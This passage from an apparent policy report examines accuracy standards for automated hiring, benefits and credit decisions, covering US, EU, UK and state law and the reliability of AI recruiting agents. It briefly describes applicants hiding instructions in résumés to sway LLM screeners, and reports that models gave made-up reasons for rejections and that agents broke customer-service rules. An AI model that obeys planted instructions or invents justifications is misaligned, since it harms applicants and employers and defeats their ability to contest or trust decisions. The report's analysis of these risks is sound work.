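| Employees in the study | Smallest correlation that passes | Correct decisions at that correlation, if half are suitable and half get in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | .36 | 62% |
| 100 | .20 | 56% |
| 1,000 | .06 | 52% |

A large company could pass this test with software that is only slightly better than chance, while a firm with 30 employees would probably fail it with an average structured interview, which has an uncorrected validity of .32.

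The Guidelines partly address the first problem. Agencies are to look closely at a procedure that has a large adverse impact and only a low correlation, found in a large study. They are also to look closely at an employer that relies solely on one test related to only one of a job's many duties. Employers should also look for alternatives that are about as valid and have less adverse impact. Evidence that is good enough to justify a pass mark may not be good enough to justify ranking applicants.

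An employer can instead show that a test is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. The EEOC does not accept this argument for tests meant to measure traits such as judgement, leadership or personality. A vendor whose AI system scores applicants on "leadership" would therefore need evidence that the scores are related to job performance.

### What is left of the Guidelines

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set out to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under this legal principle, on which the Guidelines are based, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if the employer meant no harm. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and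 unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.

The lawyers also object to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" items that an employer must document in a study of job performance. This objection has some merit, since few small employers could carry out such a study at all. The presumption is harder to accept because it assumes what a validity study is supposed to test. For example, years of experience also seem job-related, but their validity is .07.

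Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law, so applicants can still sue. The statute, as amended in 1991, still requires a practice with a disparate impact to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. But applicants can expect little help from the government. According to Epstein Becker Green, the EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may be biased.

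The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis. Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision to rescind its version of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that a proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have come out by early December. The EEOC has said that a final rule will not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

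### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

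An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in the case of a woman who was refused a loan by a German bank after it received her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it gave only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled differently, she would have had no remedy, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how the score worked.

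By the same reasoning, a vendor's score for job applicants could count as a decision if employers nearly always reject those who score low. The test is how the recipient uses the score, not how accurate it is. But an accurate score is more likely to count as a decision, because banks and employers have more reason to follow it.

Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors, but it sets no accuracy figure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and laws on aviation and machinery this summer but did not change the GDPR. The European Commission had separately proposed in November 2025 to reword the GDPR's Article 22 as a list of cases in which unaided decisions are allowed.

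### Oversight and accuracy in the AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that filters job applications, assesses eligibility for public benefits or scores people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may be tempted to defer to it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

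Article 14 doesn't ban unaided decisions, because it doesn't generally require a person to approve each case. It comes closest to a ban for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Each confirmation is a further test of the match, provided the person doesn't simply accept the system's result.

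Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and developers must state in the instructions the level and the measure they used. There are good reasons not to set a single level for uses as different as exam marking and credit. But a declared figure helps a buyer only if it is based on the right measure. The fraud system in the table of 1,000 claims could truthfully be sold as 90% accurate, although 92% of the people it accuses are honest.

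The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed most of them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act itself, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the EU's product laws.

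### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may let an AI system make significant decisions about people unaided on most legal grounds, including the organisation's own legitimate interests, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the ICO could treat a manager's quick glance at the red candidates as no meaningful involvement.

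The ICO's guidance comes closer than most to setting an accuracy requirement. A system that draws inferences about people must be "sufficiently statistically accurate" for its purpose, which the ICO treats as part of handling their data fairly. The ICO accepts that some inferences will be wrong. The employer makes the initial judgment of how accurate is sufficient.

California's privacy regulations apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, a human decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. They don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must give notice and let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Another exception covers some hiring tools if they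 work for the business's purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate, though again the standard doesn't include a numerical accuracy threshold. California's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's own discrimination law to automated hiring, so the federal changes don't remove that protection.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new act drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so adding a person who follows the tool's advice doesn't exempt a company. After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The affected person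 can have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for a meaningful human review.

That last right is limited. Lowenstein Sandler note that a company has to provide the review only where it is commercially reasonable, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. An employer that rejects 9,500 people by software could well argue that rereading thousands of files is unreasonable, even though applicants most need a review in such cases. The attorney general has until 1 January to write rules on the explanations. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the whole act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

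### The argument that no accuracy is enough

If all these rights to human intervention exist only to catch errors, they should become unnecessary as AI systems improve. But some lawyers and philosophers think people are owed more than a correct result. For example, a family whose benefits were correctly stopped may still have a complaint if the agency gave no reasons, would not listen and did not say who was responsible.

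Reasons let a person check the decision, and they show that the agency considered the case. A hearing lets the person present facts that aren't in the file, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example. Someone must also be accountable for the result, because software can't meaningfully apologize or resign.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) add the democratic argument that people who judge others should themselves be liable to be judged in the same way. A juror can imagine being on trial and could one day be tried, but a machine could do neither, however accurate its predictions.

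This argument is most convincing for criminal punishment, where a verdict also expresses a community's condemnation. It is much less convincing for renewing a prescription or paying an invoice. Rejecting a job application is somewhere in between. Many applicants would like an employer to read what they wrote, but when people handle the whole process, no general rule requires the employer to read an application or explain a rejection.

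### What can be attached to a machine's decision

Decisions made by an AI system alone can also come with reasons, hearings and liability. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable approach is to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. A human recruiter who rejects someone on a hunch may be unable to give even that explanation.

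Organisations can also let people respond before a system decides. Michigan's fraud questionnaire did this in name only, because claimants had to choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model can read a claimant's own account of what happened, which Michigan's software could not. Testers can measure whether the model gives that account the right weight.

The law can hold an organisation responsible for the decisions its AI system makes, and sometimes the supplier too. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells recruitment software, could be sued as the agent of employers that had handed part of their screening to it. In May 2025 she let an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The federal Guidelines don't cover age, and the Office of Legal Counsel left age claims out of its opinion. Holding the organisation or supplier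 liable seems better than blaming a reviewer who had a few seconds for each file.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) examines the main justifications for such a right, including accuracy, participation and reason-giving, and finds that none supports it in general. He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. Less accurate human decisions wrong more people, who may not feel they were treated with more respect.

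This reply is strong when somebody has shown that the system is more accurate. Nobody has shown this for most hiring software, so an employer that uses a language model to reject applicants can't yet claim that human decisions would wrong more people. The explanations also have to be true, because an applicant can't contest a reason that played no part in the decision. Some of the models that Castleman and colleagues tested justified their choices with nonexistent differences between résumés.

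Even then, part of the objection remains, because a person may not want a machine to judge them on a serious matter. The easiest way to respect this is to let people choose. Those who prefer a human decision could have one, knowing that it may be less accurate, and the extra errors would not affect anyone else. But the choice has to be free, and it isn't free if applicants suspect that asking for a human decision will count against them.

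### Review before a decision and appeal after it

Laws on the "right to human intervention" often don't distinguish between human review before a decision and appeal afterwards. Review beforehand covers everyone, including people who would never complain, and can prevent harm. But it takes staff time in every case, and the reviewer usually sees only the file that the system used. An appeal takes less staff time and involves the affected person, who may have new evidence. But it doesn't help people who don't appeal, and it may come too late to prevent harm such as missed rent. Britain's new law shifts protection from review beforehand toward appeal.

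American courts have long had to decide whether a person must get a hearing before benefits stop or can get one afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, because a person with no other income would have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Much the same factors determine whether a case is worth referring from an AI system to a person.

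The parties in *Mathews* also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Reversals made up 58.6% of the decisions that people had appealed at a late stage, but 3.3% of all decisions. The first figure leaves out everyone who gave up, and the second counts all their cases as correctly decided, so neither is the error rate.

Recent figures have the same problem. KFF, a health research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. In 2023 the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Both staff and software contributed to these refusals, and some appeals probably succeeded only because a doctor sent in a missing document.

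Appeals therefore reversed about 306,000 refusals, just under 10% of the total. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 82% reversal rate can't be assumed to apply to the other refusals. But if the rate of mistakes among them was only a quarter as high, about 577,000 mistakes went uncorrected, and appeals corrected only 35% of all mistaken refusals. With the weights used earlier for permanent and corrected refusals, the cost threshold would then fall only from 91% to 87%.

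Michigan's record is worse. Only about 7% of its fraud findings had gone through appeals before the 2017 review, yet the state reversed about 70% of the findings that hadn't. Given how the agency notified people, many can't have known they had anything to appeal. A right of appeal is also of little use to a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them.

An organisation can combine safeguards. It could let a system approve people unaided and have a person examine each case before a refusal. Staff would then read only 108 of the 1,000 benefit claims in the table. That wouldn't suit prescription renewals, where a wrongful approval is the more dangerous mistake. An agency that relies on appeals could also give an independent reviewer a random sample of uncontested refusals and enough time to look for new evidence. The agency could then estimate how often it wrongly refuses people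 who don't appeal.

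## Whether the bars carry over to AI agents

Most of the bars described so far apply to systems that take a fixed set of facts and return a score or a decision. An AI agent works through many steps and chooses its own actions, so it may put two candidates for the same job through different procedures. Some of the older measures still work for parts of such a task, but others only work once someone has specified what the agent will do.

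### A recruiting agent, step by step

Suppose an employer gives an agent a manager's description of a vacancy. The agent writes the selection criteria, searches for candidates, questions them, scores them, rejects most of them and replies to everyone.

| Step | What the employer can measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Writes criteria | How well they match an expert's analysis of the job | A validity coefficient, because there are no scores yet |
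| Searches | Share of a known list of suitable people whom it finds | A complete list of suitable people |
| Questions candidates | Reliability and validity, if everyone gets the same questions | Both, if the agent makes up new questions for each person |
| Scores | Validity coefficient for a fixed set of criteria | A coefficient that still holds when the agent changes the criteria |
| Rejects | Error table for the people it scored | How rejected people would have performed, and anyone the search missed |
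| Replies | Share of messages that are true and authorised | An agreed cost for a false reason or a leaked file |

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, the September 2026 review, uses an invented example in which an agent searches for a senior retrieval engineer. The manager would like candidates to have experience of multilingual work and hasn't decided where the job will be based. If the agent turns the preference for multilingual experience into a requirement, it will reject suitable people, yet its scores may still predict performance well among those who remain. The same happens if it treats missing information, such as whether someone has a work permit, as a failed requirement.

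The search is hard to check because nobody knows everyone it should have found. In one test the review describes, researchers pooled the people 21 systems had found for 691 hiring requests and used the pool as the answer key, so a suitable person whom all 21 systems overlooked would not count as missed.

Losses compound across an agent's steps. Suppose 100 suitable people exist, the search finds 80 of them, a filter keeps 90% of those, and the scoring step passes 80% of the people the filter kept. About 58 of the 100 get through, although an error table for the scoring step alone would show a sensitivity of 80%.

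The agent also affects the base rate, because it chooses the pool. If the scoring step has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and half the pool is suitable, 80% of those who pass are suitable. If the agent then searches more widely and only a tenth of the new pool is suitable, just 31% of those who pass are suitable, even though the scoring hasn't changed. An employer that tested the scoring on one pool can't assume it will get the same result on another.

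Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, predict performance much better than unstructured ones. When an agent interviews candidates and follows up on whatever seems interesting, its interviews are closer to unstructured. It may do this better than people do, but the published coefficient for structured interviews is not evidence that it does.

There is little direct evidence on recruiting agents. Of the 40 works that the review analysed, six concern systems that choose their own steps or act on their own, and only two of those systems could contact candidates themselves. One chatted with candidates to get their contact details. The other was the voice interviewer that Jabarian and Henkel tested, but recruiters still made the decisions. None of the 40 works showed that a system could safely make final employment decisions. The reviewers chose these works for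 variety, so the counts don't show how common such agents are.

### Fifty steps at 99%

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% accurate per step therefore completes 50 steps without error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To do so 99% of the time, it needs to be about 99.98% accurate per step (0.99^(1/50)), which is one error in about 5,000 steps.

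This fits an early observation from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. But the calculation can mislead, because agents can repair their mistakes and the mistakes are not independent.

If an agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and all 50 steps are right 90% of the time. How many errors it can repair probably depends on whether anything reveals them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made agents' tools fail at random, and most models coped well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused many models more trouble. A failed database query usually returns an error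 message, but a recruiting agent that misreads what the manager wanted gets no comparable signal.

The independence assumption can be wrong in either direction. Take 1,000 cases of 50 steps each, with 500 errors among the 50,000 steps.

| How the 500 errors fall | Cases with no error |
|---|---|
| Each in a different case | 50% |
| Independently | 61% |
| All in the same 10 cases | 99% |

In practice, errors cluster in particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent based on GPT-5 performed on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because of this clustering, fewer cases go wrong than the simple formula predicts, but the errors repeatedly affect the same kinds of case, and perhaps the same kinds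 of people.

An organisation can avoid this question by testing complete cases instead of steps. About 300 independent cases without an error would show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds in at least 99% of cases, however the errors within a case depend on each other. The test still has to include the early steps, because an agent that is given finished criteria and a list of candidates has an easier task.

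### Success on every run

Most published scores for agents come from trying each task once. An agent that always fails the same tasks can get the same score as one that fails at random. Researchers therefore run each task several times and measure the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds every time. This measure is called pass^k, where k is the number of runs per task. The table compares two invented agents.

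| | Agent A: 90% chance of success on every task | Agent B: always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |
| Success on all five runs | 59% | 90% |

Agent B looks better on the last measure, but agent A's errors are easier to fix. If the task is a yes-or-no decision, taking the majority answer from five runs would raise agent A's accuracy to about 99%. Agent B would repeat its mistakes in all five runs, and the agreement between runs would make the mistakes look safe.

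Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. One has 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and the other simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers measured consistency on each task by doubling the success rate, subtracting one and squaring the result. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including those from mid-2026. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved slightly while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

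More encouragingly, newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke the airline's rules less often. On the assistant tasks, though, they were no better than older models at telling their successes from their failures, which they must do if an organisation wants to refer doubtful cases. The most common violation in the airline tests was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues report violations separately from their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1%.

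They argue that requirements should become stricter as agents act more independently. In their view, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but not for an agent working alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before a pilot becomes a live service, but they don't propose figures. The benchmarks are also narrow. Only 26 of the 50 airline tasks were usable, because the others contained mistakes such as errors in the answer key.

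### Repeating one candidate's case

Running an agent several times on one candidate resembles giving a person the same test twice. Reliability in the psychologists' sense also requires a comparison between candidates:

reliability = variance between candidates / (variance between candidates + variance between runs)

Suppose candidates' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each candidate's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. Reliability is then 100 / (100 + 25) = .80, which the Department of Labor's guide calls good, and validity could be at most .89. Averaging four runs would raise reliability to .94. An agent that gave everyone 70 points would produce the same scores on every run, but if the candidates really differed, its reliability would be zero because its scores would reflect none of the differences.

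A proper retest would have the agent interview the same candidate again, as when HireVue's candidates took a second interview. Rescoring a saved transcript leaves out the variation that comes from asking different questions. Few applicants would sit through five interviews, but a sample of them could take two.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 review, notes that the choice of tasks, the judge and the running conditions can change which agent looks best. It recommends splitting the variation in results into its sources, a method familiar to test designers. An employer that did this might find its agent consistent for sales jobs but erratic for engineering jobs, a difference that a single coefficient would not show.

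High reliability would still not show that the agent measures the right thing. In an assessment-centre study cited in the recruitment review, an LLM's repeated ratings of people's traits were reasonably consistent but agreed only modestly with established measures of the same traits.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's best-known measure of agents is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

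The horizon shrinks sharply at stricter success rates. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this figure is only illustrative. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

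Even the 80% figure is less reliable than it seems. METR (2026) explained in a January note that both horizons come from one simple curve, so better performance on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. In this refit, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

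Newer systems have much longer time horizons, but the estimates are less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours at 50% success, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change their rate of growth.

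In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group, had a similar result when it tested six models on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two strongest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

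Time horizons are therefore a poor bar for decisions about people. A recruiter can reject a CV in a minute, so the task is well within any current system's time horizon. The task is still difficult because a CV contains little evidence of how someone will perform, and because nobody can check the answer automatically.

### What can change after the test

An agent that passes a test may have changed by the time it makes decisions a few months later. Vendors replace the underlying model, change the agent's instructions or connect it to new tools, and each change can alter the errors it makes. Showing that errors are rare takes thousands of cases, and the result strictly applies only to the version tested.

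An employer can test every new version of a CV filter on the same set of old files with known answers. This works less well for an agent that questions people. A new version may ask something the old one didn't, and the saved transcript has no answer to it. The employer then needs new candidates, or actors playing candidates, each time the agent changes.

Applicants also change their behaviour once they learn how a system works. Some let AI write their applications, and the review cites experiments in which models favoured text written by the same model family. Others may hide instructions in a résumé, for example in white text that a person wouldn't see. These can change an LLM's screening results, and defences that work on short documents fail more often on long ones. An agent is more exposed than a filter because it also reads websites and portfolios, and because a hidden instruction could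 make it send a message or alter a record as well as raise a score.

Hidden instructions differ from ordinary errors because thousands of applicants can copy one that works. A low error rate measured before anyone tried them therefore does not limit the error rate afterwards. Checking for hidden instructions also creates errors, and if such instructions are rare, most of the people a detector flags may be innocent.

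Adaptation may do less damage than expected. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study that found almost no change in average scores on several selection tests after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against widespread inflation of those scores, though some individuals may still have cheated successfully.

When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased agents' instructions, they found that performance can also depend on the wording. An employer therefore shouldn't rely on a test that looks different from ordinary work. It could instead run the agent on live applications for a while without acting on the results, and compare those decisions with the ones people made and, later, with how the people hired performed.

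### Committees of agents

Organisations can have several agents judge the same case and decide by majority vote. If each agent is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote of three agents is right 90% of the time, and that of a large enough group is almost never wrong.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this with 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that people often get wrong. Each item was already known to be correct or incorrect.

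In Li and Hai's model, each vote depends partly on something all the agents share and partly on chance that is specific to each agent. The correlation ρ is the proportion of the variation that is shared. However many agents vote, the error rate of the majority can't fall below:

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one agent, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The table applies the formula to agents that are each right 80% of the time.

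| Correlation between agents | Lowest error rate a majority can reach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| .3 | 6% |
| .6 | 14% |
| .9 | 19% |
| 1 | 20% |

Freely available models from different families had an average correlation of about .6. Even an unlimited number of agents this correlated would be wrong more often than three independent ones, which would be wrong 10% of the time. Running one model again was almost useless, because its votes had a median correlation of 1.00 with its earlier votes. Taking the majority of three runs reduced the average loss by only 0.001. On short judgements like these, models resemble agent B in the earlier comparison, although they are inconsistent on long tasks.

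Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of requiring every agent to agree before an adverse decision. Suppose five agents check each benefit claim, and each agent wrongly calls 10% of honest claims fraudulent. All five would call the same honest claim fraudulent in one case in 100,000 if their errors were independent, but in about one in 100 if their errors had a correlation of .6.

Li and Hai then compared ways of choosing how many votes a committee should require. Basing the number on how bad each kind of error is, and assuming errors were independent, reduced the expected loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Allowing for correlations between errors brought the reduction to 16%. Most of the gain came from the same weighing of errors that sets the threshold for a single system. The tasks were short and had clear answers, so the correlations could be quite different when agents assess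 job applicants. An organisation would have to measure them on its own cases. It would probably gain more from new evidence, such as a work sample, than from another agent reading the same file.

### Numeric gates for automation

In July 2026, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica of Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish bank, proposed a set of numbers for deciding whether to automate a task at all. In their paper, *When Not to Automate*, a task goes through five gates and then a combined check. All the risk scores run from 0 to 1.

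| Gate | Passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | At least 15% | A person keeps the task |
| Loss of unwritten expertise | Below 0.70 | A person keeps the task |
| Loss of resilience if systems fail | Below 0.70 | A person keeps the task |
| Regulatory exposure | Below 0.70 | AI does the task and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | Below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
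| Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI does the task and a person supervises |

In the researchers' examples, typing in invoices passes every test, with a combined score of 0.10. Responding to failures in live computer systems stays with people because its resilience score is 0.82. Approving loans in Britain gets a regulatory score of 0.85, so a person would have to supervise it.

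The lab's own experts set the numbers by judgement in early 2026. The researchers say that they did not fit them to data on how past automation turned out, and that a study of past decisions has no results yet. They set the 0.60 limit by looking at four invented job profiles. They report that all four would get the same outcomes with thresholds up to about 14% higher, but this shows only that the examples are not borderline.

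None of the gates requires the AI system to be accurate. The first compares costs by default, and organisations can choose whether to include the value of better quality. A cheap system that was wrong about 40% of people could pass all five.

The regulatory gate also has a gap that matters for hiring. Much of its score depends on whether a decision affects customers or involves credit. If an analyst doesn't count job applicants as customers, rejecting them scores at most about 0.64, which is too low to fail the gate, even where the law requires human review and regulators have already imposed penalties. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues designed the form for a bank and expect other users to adapt it, but the gap also affects a bank's own hiring.

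The proposal is more useful for agents where it covers whole processes rather than single tasks. It gives a warning when automated tasks make up at least 80% of the working time in a process, since steps that each seem safe can add up to a process no one can take over. A recruiting agent that ran the whole process would trigger this warning. However, the warning no longer applies if regulation requires human involvement in even one step that isn't fully automated. A legal requirement that a manager approve each final hire would therefore remove it, although the agent would still reject thousands of people unaided.

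### Fixing the procedure or testing the whole agent

The theory of base rates and unequal costs transfers to agents without much change, because it concerns the decision, not how the system reached it. For example, the threshold for refusing a claim depends on the costs of errors, so it is the same whether the probability of fraud comes from a formula or from an agent that spent an hour investigating. Reliability also transfers if the tester repeats the whole procedure.

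An agent can do more kinds of harm than a filter, however. A filter can wrongly accept or reject someone, while an agent can also contact a candidate's employer, invent a reason for a rejection or delete a file. Some of these actions are so rare and serious that no realistic test could show the risk is acceptable, so it makes more sense to deny the agent the means to take them. A bar for an agent therefore has to cover its permissions as well as its error rates.

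The validity coefficient is the hardest measure to carry over to AI agents, because it describes one way of measuring people and an agent can measure them differently for every vacancy. An employer could evaluate the agent as a whole by randomly assigning applicants to either the agent or the usual hiring process, then comparing the job performance of the people hired through each. That would capture the combined effect of the agent's criteria, search and questions. But performance data take a year or more to collect, and by then the vendor will probably have changed the model.

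Limiting what the agent may choose is more practical. It could draft the criteria and questions for a person to approve, then use the same ones for every candidate and combine the scores with a fixed formula. The employer could then estimate validity in the usual way and rerun old cases after an update. But the employer would lose some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive, including asking a candidate about something unusual in their history, so candidates with unusual histories would need a recruiter.
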